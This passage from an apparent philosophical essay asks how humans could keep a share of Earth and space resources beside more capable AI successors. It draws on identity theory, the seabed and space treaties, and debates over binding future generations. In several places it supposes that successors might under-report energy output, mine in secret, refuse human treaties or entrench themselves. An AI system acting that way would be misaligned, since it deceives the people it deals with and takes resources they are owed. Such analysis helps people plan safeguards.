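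Chalmers gives the best support for the second premise. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. If Dave has died, he must have died at some step, and it is hard to believe that 1% made the difference. If 1% still seems like enough, the steps can be made smaller, down to a single neuron. Neurons die in everyone's brain, and nobody thinks losing one kills a person.

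Chalmers makes a similar argument about consciousness. If Dave's consciousness vanished suddenly, a change to one tiny component would have ended it. If it faded, he would still behave normally and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that Dave would probably stay conscious throughout. The argument assumes that circuits can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do, which nobody has shown.

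The second premise has the same form as the sorites, an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but someone who accepts this every time must eventually call a single grain a heap. The argument also works backwards. If we start with a successor and undo the changes one at a time, and no small change can make a being human, then nobody alive today is human.

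Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that we can decide what counts as a heap by choosing a line, such as ten grains. Similarly, a country can set its voting age at eighteen even though people don't suddenly become wise on that birthday.

Parfit thinks this is much harder to accept for our own survival. He imagines operations that replace more and more of his cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo at 30. The smallest operation leaves him almost unchanged, but the largest leaves nothing of his body, memory or character, and the person who wakes up is clearly not him. No single extra cell seems enough to end his life. He therefore concludes that in the middle cases "Will that person be me?" is an empty question, because someone who knows how much of him will remain already knows everything there is to know.

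This counts against the second premise, because small changes can add up to the loss of a person. It also counts against Chalmers's view that people would survive even a complete redesign of their minds if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before, since surgeons could turn Parfit into Garbo in such stages. Survival must depend on what remains at the end as well as on the size of each step.

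Parfit (1971) had already argued in *Personal identity* that identity is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and a matter of degree in its nature. Parfit (1973) compares a similar case to being someone's relative. A third cousin is a relative just as a sister is, but the relationship involves much less.

Membership could therefore come in degrees. If each of 100 steps preserved 99% of what matters about a person, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain at the end, and the person might keep 37% of a full portion. This is less arbitrary than a single cutoff, but somebody would have to measure how much of what matters remained. A reduced portion would also be wrong for Dave if his new circuits preserved everything that matters about him.

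Philosophers are too divided for an agreement to rely on one theory of identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers whether someone would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death.

Even if Dave keeps his claim, it does not follow that all successors share it. An AI system built from scratch might match the uploaded Dave in every ability, but it would not be Dave, just as Chalmers's perfect duplicate of himself would not be Chalmers. Having the same abilities would not by itself give it Dave's claim. The small steps show only that some beings with a human claim could be very like successors.

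This reply depends on what justifies the human share. If humans have it only because they supposedly matter more than other minds, a successor just like the uploaded Dave could fairly ask for the same. If they have it because they already held it or were promised it, the difference in history is enough to justify giving Dave a share and not the successor.

### Agar and Bostrom on becoming posthuman

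Enhancement can also change what people care about. In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) argues that which experiences are valuable to people depends partly on their species, so they have a strong reason to remain human. Agar also warns that drastic ways of improving the mind could kill the person, that people who live radically longer could lose valuable experiences, and that enhanced people could tyrannise the rest.

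Agar does not oppose all enhancement. He had earlier defended parents' freedom to enhance their children if it widened the children's choices, as Bronstein (2010) explains in a review of that book. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, he defends moderate improvements and rejects only those that greatly exceed current human abilities.

According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Agar contrasts two ideals of enhancement. Transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil favour an objective ideal, under which a larger improvement in a capacity is worth more. Agar prefers an anthropocentric ideal, which judges improvements by human standards. For example, other runners admire a runner who takes ten minutes off her marathon time. If a new body let her finish in five minutes, she would no longer be taking part in the same sport.

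Agar is also suspicious of changes that nobody would want to undo. A chapter of *Truly Human Enhancement* discusses *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with calm duplicates. The duplicates are satisfied and have no wish to change back, but that is no reason for anyone else to join them.

Nick Bostrom takes the opposite view. He calls someone posthuman if their health, intellect or emotional life goes beyond anything a person could reach today without new technology. He observes that people who are already strong in some capacity often value having more of it, and argues that it would be strange if further gains lost all their value exactly where the present human range ends. He also compares becoming posthuman with growing up. A toddler who becomes an adult changes enormously, yet few adults want to change back, and we would think it a misfortune for a child never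 to develop.

That is a good answer to Agar's suspicion, though children, unlike the first posthumans, grow up among adults who were once children and can tell them what to expect. Bostrom thinks identity is safest if people change gradually, choose each step freely and keep their memories, old abilities and relationships. Those conditions would also let people stop if an early step went badly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which he co-wrote, acknowledges, citing Agar, that radically altering human minds could destroy identity or other things people value.

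*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that this hope is confused. It holds that wanting to become posthuman makes sense only if identity is something beyond a person's physical and psychological features, but that expecting to get there by uploading assumes identity is just those features. The first claim is doubtful, because people can want their friendships, memories and plans to continue whichever view is true.

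Agar's argument is advice to people about their own lives. It may persuade many of them to stay as they are, but it gives successors no authority to make that choice for them.

### Whether enhanced people would count for more

If enhanced people stayed in the reserve, they might claim priority over everyone else. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks they would have no such priority, because he treats being a person as a threshold. In his view, once a being can reason about what to do and answer for its choices, reasoning better does not raise its moral status, just as clever people have no greater right to life than others. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) disputes Buchanan's view.

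Agar replies that a threshold for moral status may be weak, so that beings with somewhat different abilities share the same status but a large enough improvement still raises it. Similarly, a language school puts students with a range of abilities into the same intermediate class but moves them up once they improve enough. Most people recognise three levels of moral status, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons, so he thinks a fourth probably exists above us. We might be unable to describe it, because understanding it could require abilities we lack. He suggests deferring to sincere and more intelligent beings about it, as students defer to better mathematicians.

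Agar expects that creating beings of higher status would be bad for ordinary people. Scientists use rhesus monkeys to study Parkinson's disease, but doctors would treat a monkey with the resulting therapy only after every human patient had received it. Beings of higher status might rightly treat us in the same way. Agar concludes that people should not create them.

Three known levels of moral status are weak evidence for a fourth, as Agar partly concedes, and deferring to experts is risky when they would benefit from their own verdict. But the dispute is not settled, because Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also thinks Buchanan's reply fails but that a different one is available. People who stay unenhanced would therefore be wise to ask for a guaranteed minimum that no enhanced member could take away, whatever their moral status.

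### Keeping the claim or emigrating

Any reserve faces a dilemma over its enhanced members. If they keep the claim, they may use the human share much as successors would, which would greatly weaken the argument that successors would use it better. Suppose successors get 1,000 units of well-being from each unit of resources and unenhanced people get 1. Successors would then add 999 units of well-being for each unit of resources they took over from unenhanced people. If people as efficient as successors came to use 90% of the human share, the average gain would fall to about 100. If they used all of it, the gain would be zero. Enhanced people could come to use that much without growing in number, because an uploaded person could keep benefiting from extra resources by running faster.

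But the original problem could then reappear inside the reserve. Enhanced people could argue that they would make better use of their neighbours' portions, or buy up the land. Keeping enhanced people as members makes a larger human share easier to defend against successors, but also makes the guaranteed minimum more important.

If enhanced people lose the claim instead, the community loses everyone who develops, as it would under Moravec's rule that the transformed must leave Earth. Nobody in the reserve would then use much more than people do today, and successors could cite this as evidence that humans need no more.

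The rule would also create bad incentives. If the portions of those who left went back to the successors, the successors could shrink the reserve by offering people attractive enhancements. If the portions went to those who stayed, neighbours would profit from declaring each other no longer human. A person with failing memory might have to choose between getting a memory implant and keeping their home.

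### Leaving with a portion

One compromise is to let people who leave take their share with them. Dividing present energy use equally would give each person about 2,400 watts, far more than the 20 watts a human brain uses. That would be a reasonable start, but those who left would receive nothing more, so Nesov's cap on growth would still apply.

The effect on those who stay depends on whether births replace the people who leave. Suppose one person in a thousand leaves each year with a full portion. If births replace them, the reserve's population stays the same, but its resources halve in about 690 years. Letting emigrants take only half a portion would double that time. If emigrants still count towards the steady human population, nobody replaces them, and each person who stays has as much as before. But their community would shrink to a tenth of its size in about 2,300 years, and might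 then have too few people to sustain all its languages and institutions.

Some of the human share also can't be moved. Emigrants can take energy or metal with them, but not their fraction of a rainforest. The portable part would have to exclude such things, and in fairness emigrants should keep a right to visit or return.

A better compromise would let people keep the claim without having to leave. In many countries, citizens remain citizens however much they change, they usually pass citizenship to their children, and foreigners can apply to join. An agreement could likewise cover everyone alive when it begins, their children within the population limit, and any AI systems that existing members chose to admit. Admission could also require approval from a majority of unenhanced people, to prevent newcomers from taking over.

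Under this rule, the gene-edited child, the person with implants and the gradual upload would all be members. New minds that members created would count as births. A copied upload would share the original's portion, and an AI trained on human writing would need an invitation. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a successor that merged with a willing person a little at a time and then claimed to be that person. But if the merged being could claim only that person's portion, humanity would lose at most one part in 8 billion of its share through a mistake about the being's identity.

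## Deferred claims to resources beyond Earth

Whichever rule of membership an agreement adopts, its human members will be unable to use a distant asteroid or star for a long time, while successors could start almost at once. People would therefore need a deferred claim. People can own things they can't yet use. A two-year-old, for example, can inherit a farm and have a trustee run it until she grows up. But she inherits the farm from someone who owned it, and nobody owns the asteroids, so a human claim to them needs another basis.

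### First appropriation and common ownership

John Locke gave the classic account of first appropriation in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He argued that people come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others and take no more than they can use before it spoils. Successors who mined one asteroid would easily meet both conditions, since millions would remain.

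Suppose people may take an asteroid only if they leave another that others may take. Then nobody may take the last one, so nobody may take the second-last either, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier one. Robert Nozick described this regress in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and settled on a weaker condition, roughly that people may claim something if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed unowned.

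On that reading, successors could take almost everything, because people who can't reach an asteroid lose nothing when someone else mines it. However, one of Nozick's own examples counts against this conclusion. Someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes the whole supply. The others are no worse off at first, since they would not have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that they would have found it themselves, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the finder's rights.

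Spacecraft have already brought asteroid samples back to Earth, so without AI successors, people might well have been mining asteroids within a century or two. From then on, they would be worse off if the successors permanently owned the asteroids than if no one did. The argument is much weaker for other galaxies, which people might never have reached by themselves.

Nozick also asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The answer is unclear under Locke's theory, and AI successors with fast probes would have strong reason to prefer one that lets them claim more.

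G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares appropriation only with leaving things unowned, when people could instead own them jointly. Cohen imagined Able, who can farm, and Infirm, who can produce nothing. If they own the land jointly, Able needs Infirm's permission to farm it, so Infirm can bargain for part of the crop. Under joint ownership, humans would be in Infirm's position and could claim a share of asteroids that only their successors can reach.

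This is a good objection, because nothing about an untouched asteroid means we should assume it starts out unowned. But joint ownership gives each side a veto, which could leave a galaxy unused for as long as they disagreed. The successors would presumably be owners too. If every individual had an equal share, 8 billion people beside a trillion successors would hold 0.8% of everything, and less each time the successors copied themselves. Humans would therefore need to fix their share before the successors multiplied.

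### Seabed sites and satellite positions

Governments have already had to decide what to keep for countries that lack the technology to use a resource. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS, 1982), nobody can own the seabed beyond national waters, but a miner owns the minerals it recovers. Alone, that rule would favour rich countries, so the convention also reserves sites for developing ones.

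The International Seabed Authority (2024), which regulates this seabed, describes its procedure for polymetallic nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock, in a policy brief. A developed state must propose an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres, valuable enough for two mining operations. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and hands over its survey data. The Authority gives one part to the applicant and puts the other in a "site bank" for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm. Applicants have good reason to divide the area fairly because they could get either part. Latecomers also get survey data they did not pay for.

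By 2024 applicants had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule sites. The Authority had allocated 502,411 square kilometres of this area to seven contractors, whose sponsors included Nauru, Tonga and Kiribati. Jaeckel et al. (2016) point out that nobody has defined "developing State" for this purpose, and that Singapore and China both obtained reserved areas. China's came partly from seabed that another Chinese organisation had contributed.

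For two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, applicants may offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead of a site. Every applicant for sulphides chose the stake, as did three of the four contractors for crusts. They evidently give up less by promising later income than by handing over a site now.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has dealt with a similar shortage in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator. Satellites too close together on the same frequencies interfere with each other. For most frequencies, the ITU gives priority to whoever files first, and a filing lapses if no satellite is in use within seven years. Tonga filed for sixteen positions in the late 1980s without owning any satellites, kept a handful after other operators protested, and rented positions out.

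Developing countries feared that first-come filing would leave them no orbital positions, so in 1988 the ITU adopted a plan for certain frequencies that gives every member state a position and enough bandwidth to serve its own territory. The plan is the closest precedent for a deferred human claim because it sets no deadline for use. But other states can degrade an unused position without taking it. In 2019 the ITU had to help some developing countries seek new positions in a similar broadcasting plan after other states' filings had degraded their original ones.

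### Seabed mining in late 2026

The seabed arrangements have not yet been tested by commercial mining, which had not begun anywhere by November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). The Authority's member states ended their annual session that summer without agreeing on rules for extraction, and blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that more than 45 countries now want a moratorium. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists the sharing of benefits among the questions unresolved in March, more than forty years after states adopted the convention.

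Meanwhile the United States, which never joined the convention, is preparing to license mining in international waters on its own. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied through its American subsidiary for a permit covering about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that parts of this area overlap with exploration contracts held by the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga. Those contracts cover areas reserved for latecomers, which the firm entered with the two states as sponsors, and it now wants to mine some of them under US law.

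Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) gives mid-December as the expected date of the US permit decision. The Authority has opened an inquiry into whether contractors broke their obligations, and the two subsidiaries have taken the Authority to court. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the first orders in the case, issued in July, which do not decide the main dispute.

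The reserve has worked reasonably well among states that accept the convention. It does much less to constrain a powerful state that doesn't, and AI successors could likewise refuse to accept a human treaty.

### Space law

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) makes space free for all states to explore and use, and requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development. Article II forbids national appropriation of celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A state can't annex an asteroid, but governments disagree about whether a company may own the metal it extracts from one, which American law has allowed since 2015. If extraction is allowed, latecomers keep their right of access to the asteroid, but earlier arrivals may already have taken its resources.

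Article 11 of the Moon Agreement (1979) gives latecomers more. It makes the resources of the Moon and the rest of the Solar System outside Earth the common heritage of mankind, and forbids anyone to own them in place. Once exploitation "is about to become feasible", the agreement's parties must set up a system for sharing the benefits fairly. Fewer than twenty states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China have not. Latecomers would also have to bargain just when the capable states were ready to start and needed them least.

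A UN working group is drafting principles on space resources. Ünüvar (2026) explains in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that the principles will not be binding, and that the group published a consolidated draft in September 2026, with six meetings planned before April 2027. An earlier version, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025), asks states to give "due regard" to those that cannot take part yet but may want to later. This recognises a deferred interest but doesn't oblige anyone to leave resources for them.

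The same version includes disputed wording that would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources. If that wording were kept, the principles would not cover the largest source of energy in the Solar System. The group's mandate, set out in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, lists benefit-sharing only as a possible subject for later work.

### The one-eighth rule

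Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose a limit on quantity. While economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness, which people could visit and study but not mine. Their main reason is that people notice exponential growth too late. If total use doubles every *d* years, the time between using a fraction *f* and using everything is

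*t = d × log₂(1/f)*.

At 3.5% growth, use doubles about every 20 years. One-eighth is three doublings from the whole, so 60 years would remain.

The estimate for the first eighth is based on iron in the asteroid belt. Elvis and Milligan put the total at about 10¹⁸ tonnes, so an eighth is about 1.5 million times the known iron ore reserves on Earth. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, or 400 years at 20 years per doubling. Adding up each year's use, starting from the 2.2 billion tonnes of ore mined in 2016, gives about 420 years. The count starts only when mining in space matches present production on Earth, which could be a long time off for humans but not for successors.

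| Growth in use | Years to use the first eighth | Years to use the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 700 | 105 |
| 3.5% a year | 420 | 60 |
| 10% a year | 160 | 22 |
| Doubling every year | 25 | 3 |

More distant material would not sustain growth for long. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, enough for about 60 more years of 3.5% growth. The Oort cloud of comets, much further out, would add another 80 years.

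The rule suits a human economy better than one run by successors. If successors doubled their use every year, a limit that gave 60 years' warning would have to take effect before they had used a single tonne of the belt's iron. An agreement with them would need to set aside a fixed quantity from the start, and it would need to last, because Elvis and Milligan would allow the rule to lapse once exponential growth had safely ended. Physical limits will eventually end that growth, and successors could then claim the other seven-eighths.

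Elvis and Milligan would apply the limit separately to each region and allow heavier use of one region if another is used less. Successors could exploit this by mining the richest asteroids and leaving the poorest for everyone else. The seabed rule could prevent this. If successors had to divide each region into parts of equal value without knowing which part they would get, they would gain nothing by dividing it unfairly.

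William MacAskill's 2025 proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* would take effect earlier. He fears that one country or company could use a temporary technological lead to seize the Solar System's resources and then outgrow everyone else without fighting. He suggests banning some kinds of ownership or requiring approval from many countries. Restrictions could start automatically once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement for any claim beyond the Solar System. He thinks such a clause might pass now without much resistance because few people expect to need it.

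If the space economy doubled every year, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to 100% in under seven years. States would have no time to negotiate new rules, so the trigger would have to activate rules they had already agreed on. MacAskill also wants such commitments to expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. A computation limit is safer beside successors, because their economy could grow a millionfold in 20 years if it doubled annually.

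### Three forms of deferred claim

Suppose an agreement gives humans a deferred claim to a star like the Sun, with 5 billion years of light left, and they ask for it after 10,000 years. Until then, the AI successors could leave the star untouched or lease it. Alternatively, humans could give up the star and take a permanent share of its output, assumed here to be 1%.

| Form of claim | Cost to successors over 10,000 years | How successors could cheat | If humans never call |
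|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched territory | 10,000 years of starlight | Mining in secret | The star's whole output goes to waste |
| Leased territory | Rent, and limits on what they may build | Making themselves hard to remove | They go on using the star |
| 1% of output | The equivalent of 100 years of starlight | Under-reporting output | Payments pile up or go back to them |

Leaving a star untouched means giving up a lot of energy, but it is fairly easy to check. Collectors around the star would warm up and glow in infrared light, which people could see with their own telescopes, though years late if the star were light years away. A small mine on an asteroid would be much harder to spot. Humans could cheat too, by keeping a claim to a star they didn't want so that they could sell their consent to its use. This form of claim makes most sense for a few places that a tenant would spoil, such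 as a planet that people hope to explore for themselves.

A lease avoids most of the waste, but the rent might be low. When the United States auctioned leases for seabed exploration off American Samoa in November 2026, only two companies attended, and the winner paid $6 million for more than 31 million acres. Successors acting together would be a single bidder. The right to take the star back would therefore be worth more to humans than the rent. That right would depend on restrictions that kept the successors from settling minds there whom nobody could fairly evict.

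However, ending a lease need not mean evicting anyone. Britain leased most of Hong Kong's land from China in 1898 for 99 years, and in 1997 it handed over the whole colony while millions of residents stayed. The example is less reassuring about enforcement, because by then China was strong enough to insist on the handover.

A share of output would not require evicting anyone, and it would suit people who want wealth but don't want to live around another star. It is also the easiest form of claim to cheat on. Film studios are notorious for accounting that shows no profit on hit films, so humans should at least ask for a share of the total energy collected rather than of any surplus. Even an honest successor would struggle to deliver energy from a star hundreds of light years away. The seabed record also gives some reason for caution, since reserved territory has gone to seven contractors,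 while the promised stakes can't pay anything until someone starts mining.

For most stars, a lease with strict limits on settlement is the best of the three options. Successors give up little if humans never claim a star, and humans who do claim one get a place they can develop as they choose.

### Stars that burn unused

One objection to any deferred claim is that stars burn whether or not anyone uses them, so waiting could waste an enormous amount of energy. Locke's spoilage condition seems to support this objection, since light that nobody collects is lost for good.

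The objection is strong against leaving whole galaxies untouched for long periods, but it has little force against a lease that lets successors collect the light until humans claim the galaxies. It also doesn't apply to asteroids and planets, which will mostly still be there in a million years. And it can't justify giving successors permanent ownership, because collecting light this century gives them no special claim to the next century's light.

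How much light a delay wastes also depends on the star. Proxima Centauri, the Sun's nearest neighbour, is a red dwarf with less than 0.2% of the Sun's output, but that is still more than 30 billion times the power humanity uses now. Astronomers expect it to shine for about 4 trillion years, so leaving it unused for 10,000 years would waste only two or three parts in a billion of its light.

A star whose light goes unused still keeps nearly all its matter. If successors learned to release the energy in that matter more efficiently than stars do, as Ord thinks possible, the light lost while humans waited would be a very small part of the energy the star could provide.

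## Whether the living can bind their descendants

A deferred claim is worth little if the people who hold it today can sign it away for everyone born later. Suppose today's humans accept a permanent reserve in return for safety. Three hundred years later their descendants ask for more, and the successors refuse because of the agreement. The descendants never agreed to those terms, and many may think their ancestors made a bad bargain.

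### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison of September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argues that no generation can bind the next. He starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without owning it outright. He reasons that if people could leave land burdened with their debts, they could spend its produce for generations ahead, and the land would belong to the dead.

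Heirs often have to pay their parents' debts, but Jefferson thinks this is only because society has made a law requiring it. No higher authority makes laws between generations, so he compares them to independent nations.

Jefferson then calculates how long an agreement can last. A majority of living adults can bind the rest, so an agreement holds until most of the adults alive at the start have died. He uses a table of 23,994 deaths from the French naturalist Buffon. A society with 23,994 births a year and the same lifespans would always contain 617,703 people, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years. After that, in his view, every constitution, law and public debt expires.

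Longer lives would lengthen the term. If everyone lived to exactly the same age *L*, there would be equal numbers of adults at every age from 21 to *L*, and half of them would die within

*(L − 21) / 2* years.

If *L* is 55, the age Jefferson uses in a simpler version of his argument, the result is 17 years. It rises to about 30 years if people live to 80 and about 490 if they live to 1,000. In the last case, someone who came of age just after the signing could spend nearly five centuries under an agreement she had no part in. Jefferson's rule protects later majorities, but it protects individuals much less once people live that long.

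One of Jefferson's examples is close to the bargain over a reserve. A king borrows from lenders in Genoa so that his generation can "eat, drink, and be merry". The lenders ask for no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝% a year forever. (They lose nothing by waiting, because a loan that grew at 5% a year for 19 years would then earn about 12⅝% of the original sum each year.) Jefferson thinks later generations owe nothing, because the borrowers got all the pleasure and left them the whole cost. A reserve is not quite so one-sided, because descendants would share in the safety.

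He also argues that the power to repeal laws isn't enough to make later generations free. Repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, he says, because representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them. Humans living beside AI successors would have a worse problem, because they couldn't repeal a limit on their own territory unless the successors agreed.

### Debts, inheritances and consent

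In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit both the land and what the dead built on it, and that if they take the benefit they should respect the builders' terms. He added that some debts, such as those incurred to repel an invasion, also help people not yet born. He concluded that obligations can pass from one generation to the next, provided that later generations don't owe more than they received.

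That is a better test than a fixed number of years, and a permanent reserve could pass it at first and fail it later. Suppose safety is worth 10 units to each generation, while the limits on development deprive the first generation of 1 unit. If that loss doubles with each generation as people learn to do more with resources, the fourth generation loses 8 units and still gains overall, but the fifth loses 16 and is worse off.

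Safety counts as a benefit if the successors protect people from plagues, asteroids and one another. If the successors are themselves the danger, they provide no more than a gangster who agrees not to burn down a shop. Similarly, under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter.

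Madison also expected trouble whenever laws expired. People would fight over property as the date approached, its value would fall, and the uncertainty would favour the shrewder and more enterprising part of society. If the whole agreement expired every 19 years, humans would have to bargain for their survival each time against successors who were much shrewder negotiators.

He preferred to say that people tacitly accept existing laws unless they object. Without tacit consent, he argued, even majority rule would fail, because every new adult would have to accept it expressly. The philosopher David Hume had already challenged this idea in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), arguing that someone carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board when the only alternative is to jump into the sea. People born in a reserve would be in much the same position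 if they had nowhere else to go. Their silence would be stronger evidence of consent if they could leave, or could object without risk.

Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. This seems to favour keeping an old settlement even if one generation is discontented with it, but it also restricts the people who sign the settlement. Burke compared the living to temporary tenants who must not ruin an estate before they pass it on. Giving up almost everything beyond Earth, on behalf of everyone who will ever live on Earth, is hard to reconcile with that duty. He also thought that a state could not preserve itself without some means of change.

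Thomas Paine attacked Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791). The English Parliament of 1689 had promised obedience to William and Mary on behalf of its descendants forever, and Paine thought "governing beyond the grave" in this way was ridiculous and tyrannical. But he accepted that an old law stays in force if nobody repeals it, because people consent to it by leaving it alone. On that point he was closer to Madison than to Jefferson. He rejected laws that nobody could ever repeal, and a permanent reserve would be such a law.

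In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes gives the most persuasive defence of binding later generations. He argues that fixed rules can make people freer, much as grammar lets them say things they otherwise couldn't. A generation that inherits a working system of elections doesn't have to invent one before it can decide anything else. A constitution can also stop one generation from selling the next into slavery.

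By this reasoning, people today could rightly bind their descendants never to attack the successors, because losing a war could end all later choices. A permanent limit on development is much harder to defend because it removes choices without directly protecting any, and it could be justified only if peace depended on it.

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being open to lawsuits is useful because it lets a company make promises that others will believe. Similarly, if humans could never bind their descendants, successors might refuse to make a deal at all. But Schelling's point supports the successors' case for a binding promise less than it would support a weaker party's. The successors hold most of the power, so they can stop humans from expanding whether or not anyone promised to stay put. A promise on behalf of all later generations would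 add little to their security, so they have little reason to insist on it.

### Descendants who owe their existence to the settlement

Successors might argue that the descendants have no grounds for complaint about the settlement. It would change where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it. If a descendant's life is worth living, the settlement has not made her worse off, because otherwise she would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit gave the best-known account of it in *Reasons and Persons*.

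Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a couple who don't plan to have children but accept $50,000 from a slaveholder to produce a child who will be his slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the deal the child would never have existed. If the non-identity reply worked, the child would have no valid complaint about being a slave. Almost everyone would say that the parents and the slaveholder have wronged the child, which suggests that people can wrong someone without making that person's life worse overall.

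Someone who judges only by consequences can also object to the settlement without showing that it harmed anyone. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the people who would have lived instead. This counts against a permanent ceiling if the same number of people would have lived better under an agreement that allowed development. The principle doesn't apply if the only alternative was extinction, because the numbers would then differ.

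The non-identity reply has a more basic weakness. At most, it answers a complaint about signing the agreement, but descendants would mainly be complaining about how the successors treat them during their own lives. Suppose a woman born in 2500 asks the successors for permission to build a telescope. She would still exist if they said yes, so refusing makes her worse off than she would otherwise be, even if she would never have been born without the agreement.

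### Agreements that might never lapse

In the past, no generation could control the next for long. The people who enforced a treaty died, and their replacements had other priorities. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could remove this limit. He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which describes a feature of the world as locked in if its long-run outcome was once uncertain but far fewer outcomes are now likely.

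MacAskill summarises how someone could use an AGI, an AI system with general abilities at least as good as a person's, to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Its makers would train it to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it. They would give it control over the police and military, or make every police and military robot obey the constitution. They would store copies of the AGI in several places in case one was destroyed, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

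Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's AI systems were loyal to it. He thinks some such treaties would benefit both sides by preventing war, though they need not last forever. Enforcing an agreement on a human reserve this reliably would be both very valuable and dangerous to people. Old treaties could be reopened, for better or worse. In 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that it would not take more of their land without the consent of three-quarters of their adult men. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could override the promise. A system that enforced the text exactly would have protected the tribes' land, but it would also have held them to any concession they later regretted.

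Ordinary international law offers some relief from old treaties. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use this rule to escape a treaty on Danube dams, even though communism had collapsed and environmental knowledge had improved.

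Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which can release parties from a treaty after an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances, would be a poor fit for a human reserve. It excludes treaties that establish a boundary, which is mainly what most proposed reserves do. Successors could also argue that the parties foresaw human development when they agreed to limit it. Even if people won the argument, they could only withdraw from the treaty or suspend it. They would then lose its guarantees and gain no right to a larger share.

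Forethought says people may become able to choose their children's preferences or permanently fix their own, which would also undermine tacit consent. If parents inside the reserve designed children who never wanted to leave, no later generation would object to the ceiling, and Madison would have to infer that they all accepted it. But their agreement would be evidence only of what their parents had wanted. A fair settlement would therefore have to restrict such design, whether by humans or successors.

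A short agreement could also gradually become permanent. MacAskill imagines a government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then another 40. After ten such periods, it would have held power for 10,230 years. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Successors could fix the human share permanently through a series of temporary treaties, if each one left people less able to bargain over the next.

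MacAskill's remedy is to make major commitments explicitly temporary, with the renewal clauses he also recommends for space resources, and he quotes Jefferson's letter in support. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

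Intelsat is good evidence that temporary terms can make a first agreement easier to reach. It is weaker evidence that renegotiation will go well when those terms expire, because the United States still wanted other countries to take part in the network. Humans would be in a similar position only if the successors still wanted something from them at every renewal.

### How courts have treated old promises

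Courts have already decided whether rights a people reserved long ago can expand. Their decisions matter here because the courts belonged to the more powerful society and sometimes ruled against their own governments.

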